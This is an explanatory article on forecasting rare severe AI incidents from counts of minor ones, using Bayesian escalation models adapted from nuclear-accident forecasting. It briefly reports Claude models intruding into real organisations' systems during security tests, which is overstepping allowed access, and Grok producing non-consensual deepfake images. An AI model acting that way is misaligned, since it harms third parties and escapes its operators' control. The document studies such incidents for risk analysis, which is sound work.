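# Forecasting rare severe AI incidents from counts of minor ones

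## What does it mean to forecast severe AI incidents from minor ones?

Forecasting severe AI incidents from minor ones is a statistical method for estimating when an AI system will next cause serious harm, used when such harm has been too rare to forecast from past cases alone. An incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though each data source defines it differently. The forecaster counts incidents of every severity, estimates how often they occur and what fraction are severe, and combines the two estimates. The idea predates its application to AI. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* (Chow, Oliver and Vignaux, 1990) treated core melts as the severe cases in a larger population of reactor incidents, and used that population to forecast the time to the next melt.

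Suppose a developer has two years of records containing sixty minor incidents and one severe one. Dividing the one severe incident by 24 months gives a very imprecise rate, with a standard 95% interval running from about one every four months to one every eighty years. If the records contained no severe incidents, the same calculation would give a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The rate of minor incidents is known much more precisely, at between roughly 1.9 and 3.2 a month. Forecasting severe incidents from minor ones is attractive because it might carry some of that precision over to the severe rate.

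Regulators may have even less data on severe incidents. California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The state's Office of Emergency Services must submit its first annual report on them to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Lesser incidents are plentiful by comparison. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, between May and July 2026.

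### Nested and separate counts

The method needs nested severity categories. Each category covers incidents of at least a given severity, so a severe incident also counts in every lower category. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives nested definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Serious AI incidents are a subset of AI incidents, and AI disasters, which disrupt the functioning of a community or a society, are a subset of serious incidents.

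Many tables instead count each incident in only one row. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) grades 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles on a four-level scale. The middle column below gives its counts, and the right-hand column gives the nested counts for the same incidents.

| Severity level | Exactly this level | At least this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 33 | 75 |
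| 2 Minor | 39 | 42 |
| 3 Substantial | 3 | 3 |
| 4 Severe | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the nested column is the sum of the separate column's numbers in that row and every row below it. A substantial incident is therefore counted in three rows, so the nested column's total (120) is not meaningful.

A forecaster wants to know from such a table how likely an incident is to reach level 3 or worse. The nested counts give 3 out of 75, or 4%. Dividing down the separate column gives 3 out of 33, or 9%, more than twice as much, because the denominator leaves out every incident that went beyond negligible. The mistake is obvious for the step from level 1 to level 2. The nested ratio is 42 out of 75, or 56%. The separate column gives 39 out of 33, or 118%, and dividing the nested count for level 2 by the separate count for level 1 gives 127%, neither of which can be a probability. But the error is only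 this visible when neighbouring categories are of similar size. It is hard to notice for the step from level 2 to level 3, where dividing 3 by 39 instead of 42 gives 7.7% instead of 7.1%.

People are most likely to mix the two forms when their counts come from two sources. Tamuz (2004) explains in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of dangerous events from American pilots, excludes accidents by design. Crash counts therefore have to come from another source, such as an accident register, and anyone calculating the share of events that are crashes has to add the crashes to the reports in the denominator.

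Nested categories also tolerate some disagreement about where the levels lie. *Forecasting severe nuclear accidents*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, proves that its escalation model keeps its structure when an analyst changes the number or classification of levels. Nesting can also reduce the damage from grading errors, which the vehicle data may well contain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* notes that known fatal crashes, including a Tesla Autopilot crash in May 2016 and an Uber crash in March 2018, are not graded "severe". If coders grade such a crash one level too low, the nested column is wrong in one row and the separate column is wrong in two. Nesting does not help if the crash is missing from the data.

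A severe incident can also be the sum of many minor ones, a possibility that Perset and Aranda allow for. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe how the chatbot Grok generated non-consensual deepfake images, at a peak of approximately 6,700 an hour. They put a single image at perhaps 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, and the millions of images together at 4 or 5. The escalation probability does not cover this kind of severe incident, because it describes single incidents that turn out worse than the rest.

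### Three things called precursors

Safety engineers call the events that come before an accident its precursors, but they use the word loosely. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) deliberately defined precursors broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents. Some people at its workshop included shifts in an organisation's culture, according to the Academy's *A Note on Definitions*. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission is stricter and reserves the term for events above a specified severity. For forecasting from counts, it matters which of three things the word refers to.

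The simplest precursor is a minor incident on the same nested scale as the severe one. It happened on a particular date, did a little harm, and would still count in the same row of the nested table, and in higher rows too, if it had turned out worse. Severe incidents stay in the count for the same reason, and they can be precursors themselves. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, describes a Connecticut hospital where a woman died after staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Three days later another woman died in the same operating room in the same way.

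A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. Corcoran's examples are a driver who runs a red light at a busy intersection and hits nobody, and a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant while the workers happened to be at lunch. Such events are hard to grade because each has an actual severity and a potential one. Gomez and colleagues met a related problem when they graded an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. They rated its realised harm 2 or 3 on their scale and its potential harm 4 or 5. A forecaster can grade incidents by either severity but has to use the same one throughout.

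Whether near misses enter the table depends on the source. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events, while a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act generally requires harm that has already happened, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out. The OECD classifies near misses separately, as "AI hazards". Where a source includes near misses and grades by actual harm, they fall at the bottom of the scale and work like any other minor incident.

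The third sense is a condition or capability that makes accidents possible. In July 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were meant to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The misconfiguration was a precursor in the Academy's broad sense, and arguably so was the models' skill at breaking into computers. Neither is an event that one can count by month. Such conditions help explain how often incidents happen or how severe they are, and an analyst who adds them to the count of incidents is combining different kinds of things.

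From here on, "precursor" means a less severe event whose count is used to forecast a more severe one. It is usually a minor incident on the same nested scale.

### Rates, probabilities and how to be unsure of them

Imagine a copyist who transcribes a long medical manuscript by hand and makes occasional mistakes. Most are harmless misspellings, but a rare one changes a dose. The mistakes that change a dose are a subset of all the copyist's mistakes.

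Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, here the number of pages copied. For AI systems it might be months, miles driven or tasks run. The incident rate, λ, is the expected number of incidents of any severity per unit of exposure, here slips per page. The escalation probability, p, is the chance that a slip changes a dose.

Exposure is often hard to measure. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. But the three incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, so an analyst who counts runs gets twice the rate. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident, in transcripts that the first review had missed, and had then searched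 about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity. Four in 481 million is a far lower rate than three in 141,006, but the company had deliberately searched more widely, and activity in which the incident could not have happened does not count as exposure. A first scan for signs of internet access passed only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts on for closer review.

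The simplest assumption is that the copyist's slips form a Poisson process, meaning that they occur one at a time, independently of one another, and at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ slips per page, the chance of t clean pages in a row is e^(−λt). At 0.2 slips per page, the chance of ten clean pages in a row is about 14%.

Nobody knows λ or p exactly, so Bayesian statistics gives each of them a probability distribution, called the prior before the analyst looks at the data and the posterior afterwards. The usual choice for a rate is a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers, and the usual choice for a probability is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Both priors can be read as imaginary earlier data. A gamma prior might stand for 2 slips in 10 pages, and a beta prior for 1 dose-changing slip among 20. The analyst then updates each prior by adding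 the real counts to the imaginary ones. Suppose the copyist makes 40 slips in 200 pages and none of them changes a dose. The posterior for λ then amounts to 42 slips in 210 pages, and the posterior for p to 1 dose-changing slip among 60.

The slip rate is more certain than the escalation probability. The slip rate is 0.2 a page, give or take about 0.03. The escalation probability has a mean of 1.7%, with an even chance of being below 1.2% and a one-in-twenty chance of being above 5%. It also depends heavily on the one imaginary dose-changing slip in the prior, because the real pages contain none.

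The predictive distribution is the forecast for a future observation after averaging over what is still unknown about the rates. It can differ considerably from a forecast that plugs in the best estimates. Multiplying the best estimates, 0.2 and 1/60, gives one dose-changing slip every 300 pages. At that rate, the copyist would have less than a 4% chance of finishing the next 1,000 pages without one. Averaging over both posteriors raises the chance to about 23%, mainly because p may be much smaller than its mean, which would make 1,000 pages without a dose-changing slip unsurprising.

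### The assumptions

*Forecasting severe nuclear accidents* calls its forecasts more accurate, meaning that they are less uncertain than forecasts based only on accidents of the same severity. This is an improvement only if the three assumptions that reduce the uncertainty are true, and for AI there is reason to doubt each of them.

A forecast from past incident counts assumes a stable incident rate. For AI, the rate can change because developers replace their models every few months, and incidents can cluster because a fault in one model can cause them in many places at once. Measuring exposure in tasks instead of months corrects for growth in use but for neither of these problems. In the nuclear case, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, rejected both Poisson regression and Bayesian updating, arguing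 that the accidents violate the independence those methods assume. Reporting can change too. Tamuz warns that the number of voluntary reports in aviation can rise or fall without any reliable connection to underlying safety, so a stable rate in the record also requires a stable probability that an incident is recorded.

The forecast assumes that p, the probability that an incident is severe, stays constant. But if an AI agent gains permission to move money or alter live databases, its errors can do more damage, so p rises even if λ, the rate of incidents, stays the same. The total count of incidents would not reveal this change. The autonomous-vehicle data may show such a shift, since the frequency of incidents has levelled off while the severity-weighted series trends upward. However, the trend is not statistically significant by conventional standards, and only three incidents were rated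 above "minor", so this is weak evidence.

Counts of minor incidents can help to forecast severe ones when both arise from the same process. If a manuscript has lost the leaf that held a warning, a copy will omit the warning and could kill someone, but counting the copyist's slips of the pen would not have helped to forecast that error. Industrial safety has long assumed that minor and severe accidents share causes. Tamuz cites Heinrich's 1931 work for the belief that only chance separates near accidents from accidents. That work is the source of the well-known triangle of 300 no-injury accidents and 29 minor injuries for every major one. Corcoran holds that lesser and graver events generally have the same causes, and that each level of severity is about ten times as common as the next level up. He calls the evidence for the factor of ten anecdotal and bases the claim of shared causes on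 experience with investigations, which is rather thin support for a numerical forecast. With AI, the assumption seems reasonable for an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files, whether in a test folder or a customer's database. It seems much less reasonable for an attacker who uses a model to plan a single large crime and has no reason to commit smaller ones first.

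## How does the escalation model predict the next severe incident?

Chow and colleagues called their version the random escalation model and used it to forecast complete core melts in American reactors and in reactors worldwide. Earlier forecasts of core melts had used some parts of the model.

### Earlier forecasts of core melts

In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts usually started from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), in which a team under Norman Rasmussen estimated the probability of a core melt from engineering analysis. Later analysts tried to correct that estimate with operating experience. Lewis (1984), in *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, used an approximation to Rasmussen's results as his prior and treated the operating record to date, which contained no core melts, as a single experiment. This lowered the mean probability of a melt by a factor of 2 to 4.

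That calculation ignores reactor failures that didn't cause a melt. In a second note three months later, Lewis (1984) wrote the probability of a melt as the product of two factors, which are also the two parts of an escalation model: the probability that a precursor occurs and the probability that the rest of the safety system then fails. He updated on the number of precursors as well as on the absence of a melt. The estimate again fell by a factor of 2 to 4 for reasonable choices of the parameters, though he presented the model only as an illustration.

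Researchers had used near misses in such estimates even earlier. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) built a distribution for the frequency of core melts from the operating record, including near misses, and then modified it with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method*, a letter to the editor apparently responding to their paper, called the approach a misapplication. Chow and colleagues followed the usual Bayesian order, in which opinion supplies the prior and the observed data then update it.

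Before the escalation model, Chow and Oliver (1988) had forecast core melts from incidents of the same severity in *Predicting nuclear incidents*. They compared a prior from WASH-1400 with the more convenient gamma prior and worked out when the gamma is appropriate. They then estimated the expected time to the first complete core melt, the median time to the next partial one, and the chance of at least one severe incident in the next decade. As operating experience accumulated, the failure rate for complete melts had been decreasing, while the rate for partial melts had "increased dramatically". A model that treats the two kinds of melt separately cannot use the rise in partial melts to revise the rate for complete ones. If a complete melt is a partial melt that escalated, more partial melts should raise the forecast for complete ones, unless escalation has become less likely.

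### What the 1990 paper added

The 1990 model updates the failure rates and the other parameters together, using data from both severe and minor accidents. Chow and colleagues based their priors for the failure rates on extensive engineering judgement about the probability of a core melt. They then calculated predictive distributions for the time to a melt and compared them with the results of Rasmussen, Lewis and others.

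Relying on engineering judgement is a weakness when melts are so rare, because the data can correct a bad prior only slowly. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) later compared the industry's risk assessments with the accidents that had happened. He concluded that the record, with some simplifying assumptions, was sufficient to rule those assessments out. A prior based on such assessments would have started too low.

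*Forecasting severe nuclear accidents* also contains three theorems. One, the Separable Updating Theorem, says that an analyst can update the parameters of even a general escalation model in a simple form. Another says that the model keeps its structure when the severity levels change. The third concerns the reproducibility of "Poisson-Binomial" models, in which incidents arrive as a Poisson process and each one either escalates or does not. Reproducibility presumably means that the escalated incidents form a Poisson process too, a fact the whole method depends on.

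The model is closely related to the event tree, a diagram that safety engineers draw to trace an accident from its first fault through each point where a safeguard can hold or fail. According to *Forecasting severe nuclear accidents*, the escalation model's structure includes forecasts from event trees and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's models of accident consequences. Unlike a bare event tree, the Bayesian version estimates the probabilities on the branches from data and carries the remaining uncertainty about them into the forecast.

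### Deriving the forecast

The simplest version has two levels, "any incident" and "severe". Suppose for a moment that the forecaster knows the incident rate λ and the escalation probability p exactly. The number of incidents in a future period of length t then has a Poisson distribution with mean λt, so the chance of exactly k incidents is

e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

If k incidents happen and each escalates independently of the others, the chance that none of them is severe is (1 − p)^k. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over every possible k gives the chance of getting through the period without a severe incident:

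P(no severe incident by t) = e^(−λt) × e^(λt(1−p)) = e^(−pλt)

This is the same formula as for a Poisson process with rate pλ, so severe incidents also follow a Poisson process, but at a lower rate. With 2.5 incidents a month and an escalation probability of 1%, a severe incident would occur every 40 months on average.

In practice the forecaster has to learn λ and p from a record of n incidents, s of them severe, over an exposure T. The probability of such a record is proportional to

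λ^n e^(−λT) × p^s (1 − p)^(n−s)

The first part of this expression contains only λ and the second only p. If the forecaster's beliefs about λ and p were independent before the update, they remain independent after it, so the forecaster can calculate each updated belief separately.

Now let the prior for λ be a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Let the prior for p be a beta distribution with parameters c and d, whose density is proportional to p^(c−1) (1 − p)^(d−1). Multiplying each prior by its part of the expression above only changes the exponents, so the posteriors are distributions of the same kind:

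λ ~ Gamma(a + n, b + T)

p ~ Beta(c + s, d + n − s)

The model assumes that λ and p are independent before any incidents are observed. A company that trains its staff badly may have both more incidents and worse ones, and a forecaster who believes this should not make that assumption. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) describes a similar problem for engineered safety systems, where the chance that a system fails in normal conditions differs from the chance that it fails during an accident, though the two are related. It uses a joint prior to express the dependence, but the simple formulas then no longer apply.

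The forecast needs the average of e^(−pλt) over both posteriors. It is easiest to average over λ first, holding p fixed. The exponential e^(−pλt) combines with the gamma density to give another gamma shape, with b + T + pt in place of b + T. The ratio of the two normalising constants is the average:

P(no severe incident by t, given p) = (1 + pt/(b + T))^−(a+n)

The full forecast is the average of this expression over the beta posterior for p. This average has no elementary formula, but it is a value of Gauss's hypergeometric function. A spreadsheet can compute it by dividing the range of p into narrow slices, evaluating the expression in each, and adding up the results weighted by each slice's posterior probability.

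Sometimes a forecaster would rather count in incidents than in months, perhaps because nobody knows how quickly incidents will arrive. The chance that none of the next m incidents is severe is the average of (1 − p)^m over the posterior for p. Writing α for c + s and β for d + n − s, it is a product of m fractions:

β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+m−1)/(α+β+m−1)

The same probabilities arise from drawing balls at random from an urn that starts with α red balls and β white ones, if each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. Each white ball drawn makes the next draw a little more likely to be white, just as each incident that doesn't escalate makes the forecaster a little more confident that the next one won't either. The incident rate does not appear in the product.

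### An example with sixty incidents

The developer with 24 months of records had 60 incidents, one of them severe. Let the prior for λ be flat, with the same density at every positive rate (a = 1 and b = 0). This prior has an infinite total, so it is not a true probability distribution, but the posterior is one as soon as there is some exposure. Let the prior for p be Beta(2, 198), which stands for 2 severe incidents among 200 imaginary ones and so carries more weight than the 60 real incidents.

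The posterior for λ is Gamma(61, 24), with a mean of 2.54 incidents a month and a standard deviation of 0.33. The posterior for p is Beta(3, 257), with a mean of 1.15% and a standard deviation of 0.66 percentage points. In relative terms, the forecaster is more than four times as uncertain about p as about λ.

For the next 12 months, t/(b + T) is one half, and the chance of no severe incident for a given p is (1 + p/2)^−61. That chance is 86% if p is 0.5%, 74% if p is 1%, and 55% if p is 2%. Its average over the posterior for p is 71.8%, so the chance of at least one severe incident in the next year is about 28%.

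Almost all of the uncertainty that matters here is about escalation. If the developer learned that the incident rate was exactly 2.54 a month, the forecast would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. More data on minor incidents would therefore do little to improve the forecast unless it also provided evidence about p.

The forecast is consistent when measured in incidents. The next incident has a 3/260 chance, or about 1.2%, of being severe. Thirty incidents, roughly a year's worth at the current rate, have a 28% chance of including at least one severe incident. That chance passes 50% at about 67 incidents.

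### Why the waiting time has a long tail

A forecaster could multiply the two posterior means, which gives 0.029 severe incidents a month, and treat that rate as known. The waiting time would then be exponentially distributed. Wortman, Kee and Nelson (2020), in *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA*, point out that certain modelling assumptions behind probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's standard method, guarantee an exponential time to core damage, with the computed damage frequency as its rate. The table compares this kind of forecast with the escalation model's forecast for the same 60 incidents.

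| | Escalation model | Known rate of 0.029 a month |
|---|---|---|
| No severe incident in 1 year | 72% | 70% |
| No severe incident in 5 years | 25% | 17% |
| No severe incident in 10 years | 10% | 3% |
| Median waiting time | 27 months | 24 months |
| Mean waiting time | 52 months | 34 months |

The choice of model hardly matters over one year, but over ten years the escalation model gives more than three times as high a chance of no severe incident as the alternative does.

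As with the copyist, the gap comes mainly from the possibility that p is well below its mean. Averaging over any uncertain rate r gives a higher chance of no severe incident than using the mean of r, because e^(−rt) is convex in r.

We can also understand the tail by following the forecast over time. An exponential waiting time is memoryless, so a forecaster who is certain of the rate expects 0.029 severe incidents next month whether the last one was yesterday or five years ago. Under the escalation model, the forecast changes as evidence accumulates. If the developer went five years without another severe incident, while lesser incidents continued at the present rate, the expected number for the following month would fall from 0.029 to about 0.018. This would happen even if the AI system had become no safer, because the quiet years would be evidence that p had been low all along.

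The tail can be so long that the mean waiting time is infinite. For given values of λ and p the mean is 1/(pλ), and averaging this over the posteriors gives

mean = (b + T)/(a + n − 1) × (c + d + n − 1)/(c + s − 1)

In the example, the mean is 24/60 × 259/2, or 51.8 months. The formula is valid only if a + n and c + s are both greater than 1. The second condition can easily fail when there have been no severe incidents. If none of the 60 incidents had been severe and the forecaster had used a uniform prior for p, with c = d = 1, then c + s would equal 1 and the mean would be infinite.

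The mean wait in that case is infinite, but the median is about 24 months, so there is an even chance of a severe incident within two years. The mean is infinite because the data cannot rule out very small values of p. An escalation probability between 0.001% and 0.01% is about a tenth as likely as one between 0.01% and 0.1%, but it implies waits ten times longer, so the two ranges add about the same amount to the mean. Each lower tenfold range adds about that amount again, so the total grows without limit.

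A mean that depends on waits of thousands of years is no use for planning. The median wait and the chance of a severe incident within a stated period avoid this problem because they depend mainly on values of p that the record provides evidence about. A developer reporting such a forecast should give one of these and leave out the mean, even when it is finite.

### Three levels of severity

Real severity scales usually have more than two levels, and the model handles them by using one escalation probability for each step up. *Deciding the Optimal Shutdown Time Incorporating the Accident Forecasting Model* (Yang, 2018) describes a three-level version for nuclear plants. A critical accident involves at least partial melting of the core and a release of radioactivity into the air. A serious accident heavily contaminates equipment or workers, or threatens the reactor's last safety system. All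 other accidents are minor. When these categories are nested, level 0 contains all accidents, level 1 contains the serious and critical ones, and level 2 contains only the critical ones.

Write p₁ for the chance that an incident reaches level 1, and p₂ for the chance that a level 1 incident goes on to reach level 2. The rate of level 2 incidents is λp₁p₂. If the nested counts are n₀, n₁ and n₂, and each escalation probability has its own beta prior, the posteriors are

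λ ~ Gamma(a + n₀, b + T)

p₁ ~ Beta(c₁ + n₁, d₁ + n₀ − n₁)

p₂ ~ Beta(c₂ + n₂, d₂ + n₁ − n₂)

The n₁ incidents count as successes for the first step and as trials for the second, so the counts have to be nested. The level 2 forecast replaces p with p₁p₂ in the earlier formula and averages over both beta posteriors.

Suppose that 12 of the developer's 60 incidents were at least moderate and that the severe one was among them. Let the prior for p₁ be Beta(20, 180) and the prior for p₂ be Beta(2, 18), so that one incident in ten is expected to escalate at each step. The posteriors are Beta(32, 228) and Beta(3, 29). Yang sorts each future period by the worst accident in it, which he does by subtracting the forecasts for neighbouring levels. The chance that the worst incident is moderate, for example, is the chance of at least one incident at level 1 or above, minus the chance of at least one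 at level 2. For the developer's next month this gives:

| Worst incident in the month | Probability |
|---|---|
| None at all | 8% |
| Minor | 65% |
| Moderate | 24% |
| Severe | 3% |

The moderate incidents have not changed the forecast for severe ones. With these priors, the product p₁p₂ has the same Beta(3, 257) posterior as in the two-level example, so the chance of a severe incident in the next year is still 28%. It would be 28% whether 3 or 40 of the 60 incidents had been moderate or worse, because more moderate incidents raise the estimate of p₁ and lower the estimate of p₂ by just enough to cancel. The middle level can therefore be merged into the one below it without changing the forecast, which is an example of the result that the model still holds when its levels change.

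The cancellation occurs because the two priors describe one consistent imaginary record, of 200 incidents in which 20 were at least moderate and 2 were severe. It fails, for example, if both steps have the prior Beta(2, 18), which still makes each escalation probability 10% on average. The estimated chance that an incident becomes severe is then 1.6% with 12 incidents that were at least moderate, and 0.8% with 3. In this case the imaginary record for the second step contains 20 incidents that were at least moderate, while the record for the first step contains only 2. The forecaster in effect has outside knowledge of how moderate incidents develop, perhaps from tests or from another company, so the number of moderate incidents should affect the forecast.

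Each additional level adds another probability to average over. Yang (1990) warned in *An Approximation Method in Bayesian Prediction of Nuclear Power Plant Accidents* that the time to the next incident often has no neat formula, even with convenient priors, and that a model with many parameters was practically unsolvable by direct integration. His approximation split the problem into repeated steps, each with only a few integrals. *Predicting Nuclear Power Plant Accidents in Korea* (1993) combined a similar approximation with the Separable Updating Theorem to forecast the time to accidents of several levels. A modern computer can avoid the difficulty by drawing a hundred thousand values of λ, p₁ and p₂ from their posteriors and averaging e^(−λp₁p₂t) over the draws.

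### Has anyone applied the model to AI?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of the escalation model to AI incidents. The mathematics also applies beyond reactors. In *Safety Analysis using bayesian approach*, Yang (2007) adapted it to safety accidents in general, with priors on the accident rate and on each escalation probability.

Existing work on AI covers parts of the method. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) forecasts the total number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news reports. The data run from January 2018 to October 2024 and peak at 844 in one month in early 2024. The paper projects the totals to 2030 in three scenarios using exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight than older ones. This kind of forecast could replace the estimate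 of λ, but it has no escalation step, so it doesn't give the probability of a severe incident by a given date.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as combining scenarios that lead from hazards to harms with estimates of how likely and how severe each path is. The established techniques they review include event trees. An event tree for an AI agent might start with a wrong command, then branch on whether a permission check blocks it and on whether a backup exists. The escalation model would estimate the probability of each branch from incident records, if enough of them showed what happened at each step.

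The model needs a count of incidents that did not escalate, including those that did little or no harm, with every incident graded on the same scale. Such records are hard to get. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely record them. They also note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

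## When do minor incidents add any information?

In the three-level example, the number of moderate incidents had no effect on the forecast for severe ones. With some ordinary priors, the number of minor incidents has no effect either, so sixty minor incidents in two years lead to the same forecast as six hundred.

### Why the minor count can cancel

Severe incidents arrive at the rate pλ, as before, and all other incidents at the rate (1 − p)λ. If λ and p are known and incidents escalate independently of one another, these are two independent Poisson processes, and a month with unusually many minor incidents is no more likely than any other month to contain a severe one. A count of minor incidents can therefore improve the forecast only by providing information about the severe rate. Whether it does depends on how the forecaster's prior beliefs about the two rates are related.

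Call the severe rate x and the non-severe rate y, so that x = pλ and y = (1 − p)λ. Let the priors be λ ~ Gamma(c + d, b) and p ~ Beta(c, d), independent of each other. Their joint density is proportional to

λ^(c+d−1) e^(−bλ) × p^(c−1) (1 − p)^(d−1)

To rewrite this in terms of x and y, replace λ with x + y and p with x/(x + y), then divide by x + y to allow for the change of variables. The powers of x + y add up to zero and disappear, leaving

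x^(c−1) e^(−bx) × y^(d−1) e^(−by)

The first half contains only x and the second only y. The severe rate therefore has a Gamma(c, b) prior, the non-severe rate has a Gamma(d, b) prior, and the two are independent.

The data do not connect them. A record of n incidents, s of them severe, over an exposure T has a probability proportional to

x^s e^(−xT) × y^(n−s) e^(−yT)

which splits in the same way. The posterior for the severe rate is Gamma(c + s, b + T), and the forecast is

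P(no severe incident by t) = (1 + t/(b + T))^−(c+s)

The total n has cancelled out. The proof requires the first parameter of the gamma prior to equal c + d. The prior for λ then contains as many imaginary incidents as the prior for p, so both priors can describe the same imaginary record. Moderate incidents cancelled for the same reason.

### Sixty incidents or six hundred

The developer with 24 months of records had one severe incident. A flat prior for λ is Gamma(1, 0). Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians often use when they know almost nothing about a probability, has c + d = 1, so the condition holds. The chance of at least one severe incident in the next 12 months is 1 − 1.5^(−1.5), or 46%. The table compares the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior with the Beta(2, 198) prior from the earlier example.

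| Incidents in 24 months, one of them severe | Forecast with p ~ Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Forecast with p ~ Beta(2, 198) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% | 5% |
| 60 | 46% | 28% |
| 600 | 46% | 62% |
| 6,000 | 46% | 69% |

Under Beta(0.5, 0.5), ten times as many incidents raise the estimate of λ about tenfold and lower the estimate of p about tenfold. Under Beta(2, 198), the forecaster starts out fairly confident that one incident in a hundred is severe. Going from 60 incidents to 600 still raises the estimate of λ about tenfold, but it lowers the estimate of p only about threefold, from 1.15% to 0.375%, so the forecast rises.

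The average severe rate makes the role of the priors easier to see. If λ has the prior Gamma(a, b), then

mean severe rate = (c + s)/(b + T) × (a + n)/(c + d + n)

and n appears only in the second fraction. When a equals c + d, that fraction is 1. When c + d is larger than a, the forecaster knows more about how incidents escalate than about how often they happen, and every additional minor incident raises the forecast. When a is larger, every additional minor incident lowers it. A company might know from years of logs how often its system fails but have only just begun to grade the failures. For that company, one more minor incident is mildly good news, because it is one more failure that did not escalate.

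As n grows, the second fraction approaches 1 whatever the priors. Going from 600 incidents to 6,000 therefore adds only seven percentage points to that forecast, and no number of minor incidents would take it beyond about 70%. Minor counts matter most while the record is small compared with the outside evidence about p.

Minor incidents also do little to make the estimate of the severe rate more precise. With the Beta(2, 198) prior, the standard deviation of the severe rate is 59% of its mean after 60 incidents and 58% after 6,000.

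Outside knowledge of p must also refer to the same kind of incident as the count. Suppose that 540 of the 600 incidents are trivial glitches, which the people who estimated one in a hundred would not have counted. The rise from 28% to 62% is then a mistake. A forecaster who uses Beta(0.5, 0.5) cannot make this mistake, because that forecast does not depend on the number of non-severe incidents, including glitches.

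### The part-whole correlation

When counts are nested, meaning the total includes the severe incidents, months with many incidents will also have many severe ones, even if minor incidents predict nothing. An analyst therefore can't use this correlation to find out whether minor incidents predict severe ones.

Suppose that a month has m expected incidents, and that the severe and non-severe counts are independent Poisson variables with means pm and (1 − p)m. The variance of the severe count is pm and the variance of the total is m. The severe count varies together with the total only because it is part of it, so their covariance is just the variance of the severe count, pm. Therefore

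correlation = pm / √(pm × m) = √p

With an escalation probability of 1%, the correlation is 0.1, which an analyst would probably dismiss. The correlation is much larger between neighbouring severity levels. Of the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, 42 were at least "minor", so the monthly counts for the two lowest nested levels would have a correlation of about 0.75 even if negligible incidents had no predictive value. With 24 months of data, a correlation above about 0.4 is usually considered statistically significant.

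Subtracting the severe incidents from the total before calculating the correlation removes the overlap between the two counts. A correlation can remain because both counts grow as a product gains users. Dividing each count by exposure removes that effect if the exposure figures are accurate, but an error in a shared denominator pushes both rates in the same direction. A correlation that remains after both steps is some evidence that the rates of minor and severe incidents move together.

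### Learning about escalation from elsewhere

Counts of minor incidents may be uninformative on their own, so the forecaster needs evidence about p from outside the record. In the nuclear industry, analysts in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme calculate p by estimating the probability that an event reported by a plant operator leads to core damage. The programme's first results, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979.

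The simplest way to turn these probabilities into a frequency is to add them up and divide by the years of reactor operation. Ten events in 100 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, give an estimate of one damaged core every 10,000 reactor-years. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares this method with three other estimators, named after Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson, on data from 1990 to 1993. All these estimates depend on the engineering analysis behind each probability.

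Real accidents are too few to show which estimator is best, so Bier and Yi (1995) used simulation in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true accident frequency and can see how close each estimator comes to it. This can show whether an estimator is biased or erratic, but not whether real precursors are related to real accidents, because the experimenter has to assume that relationship when building the simulation.

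Bier and Yi examined this connection in another 1995 paper, *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, which cites the escalation model of Chow and colleagues. If one of two backup pumps from the same manufacturer fails during a minor incident, the forecaster should trust the other less and raise the estimate for an accident in which both fail. Priors that treat the pumps as independent rule out this inference, just as independent priors for x and y stop minor incidents from affecting the severe forecast.

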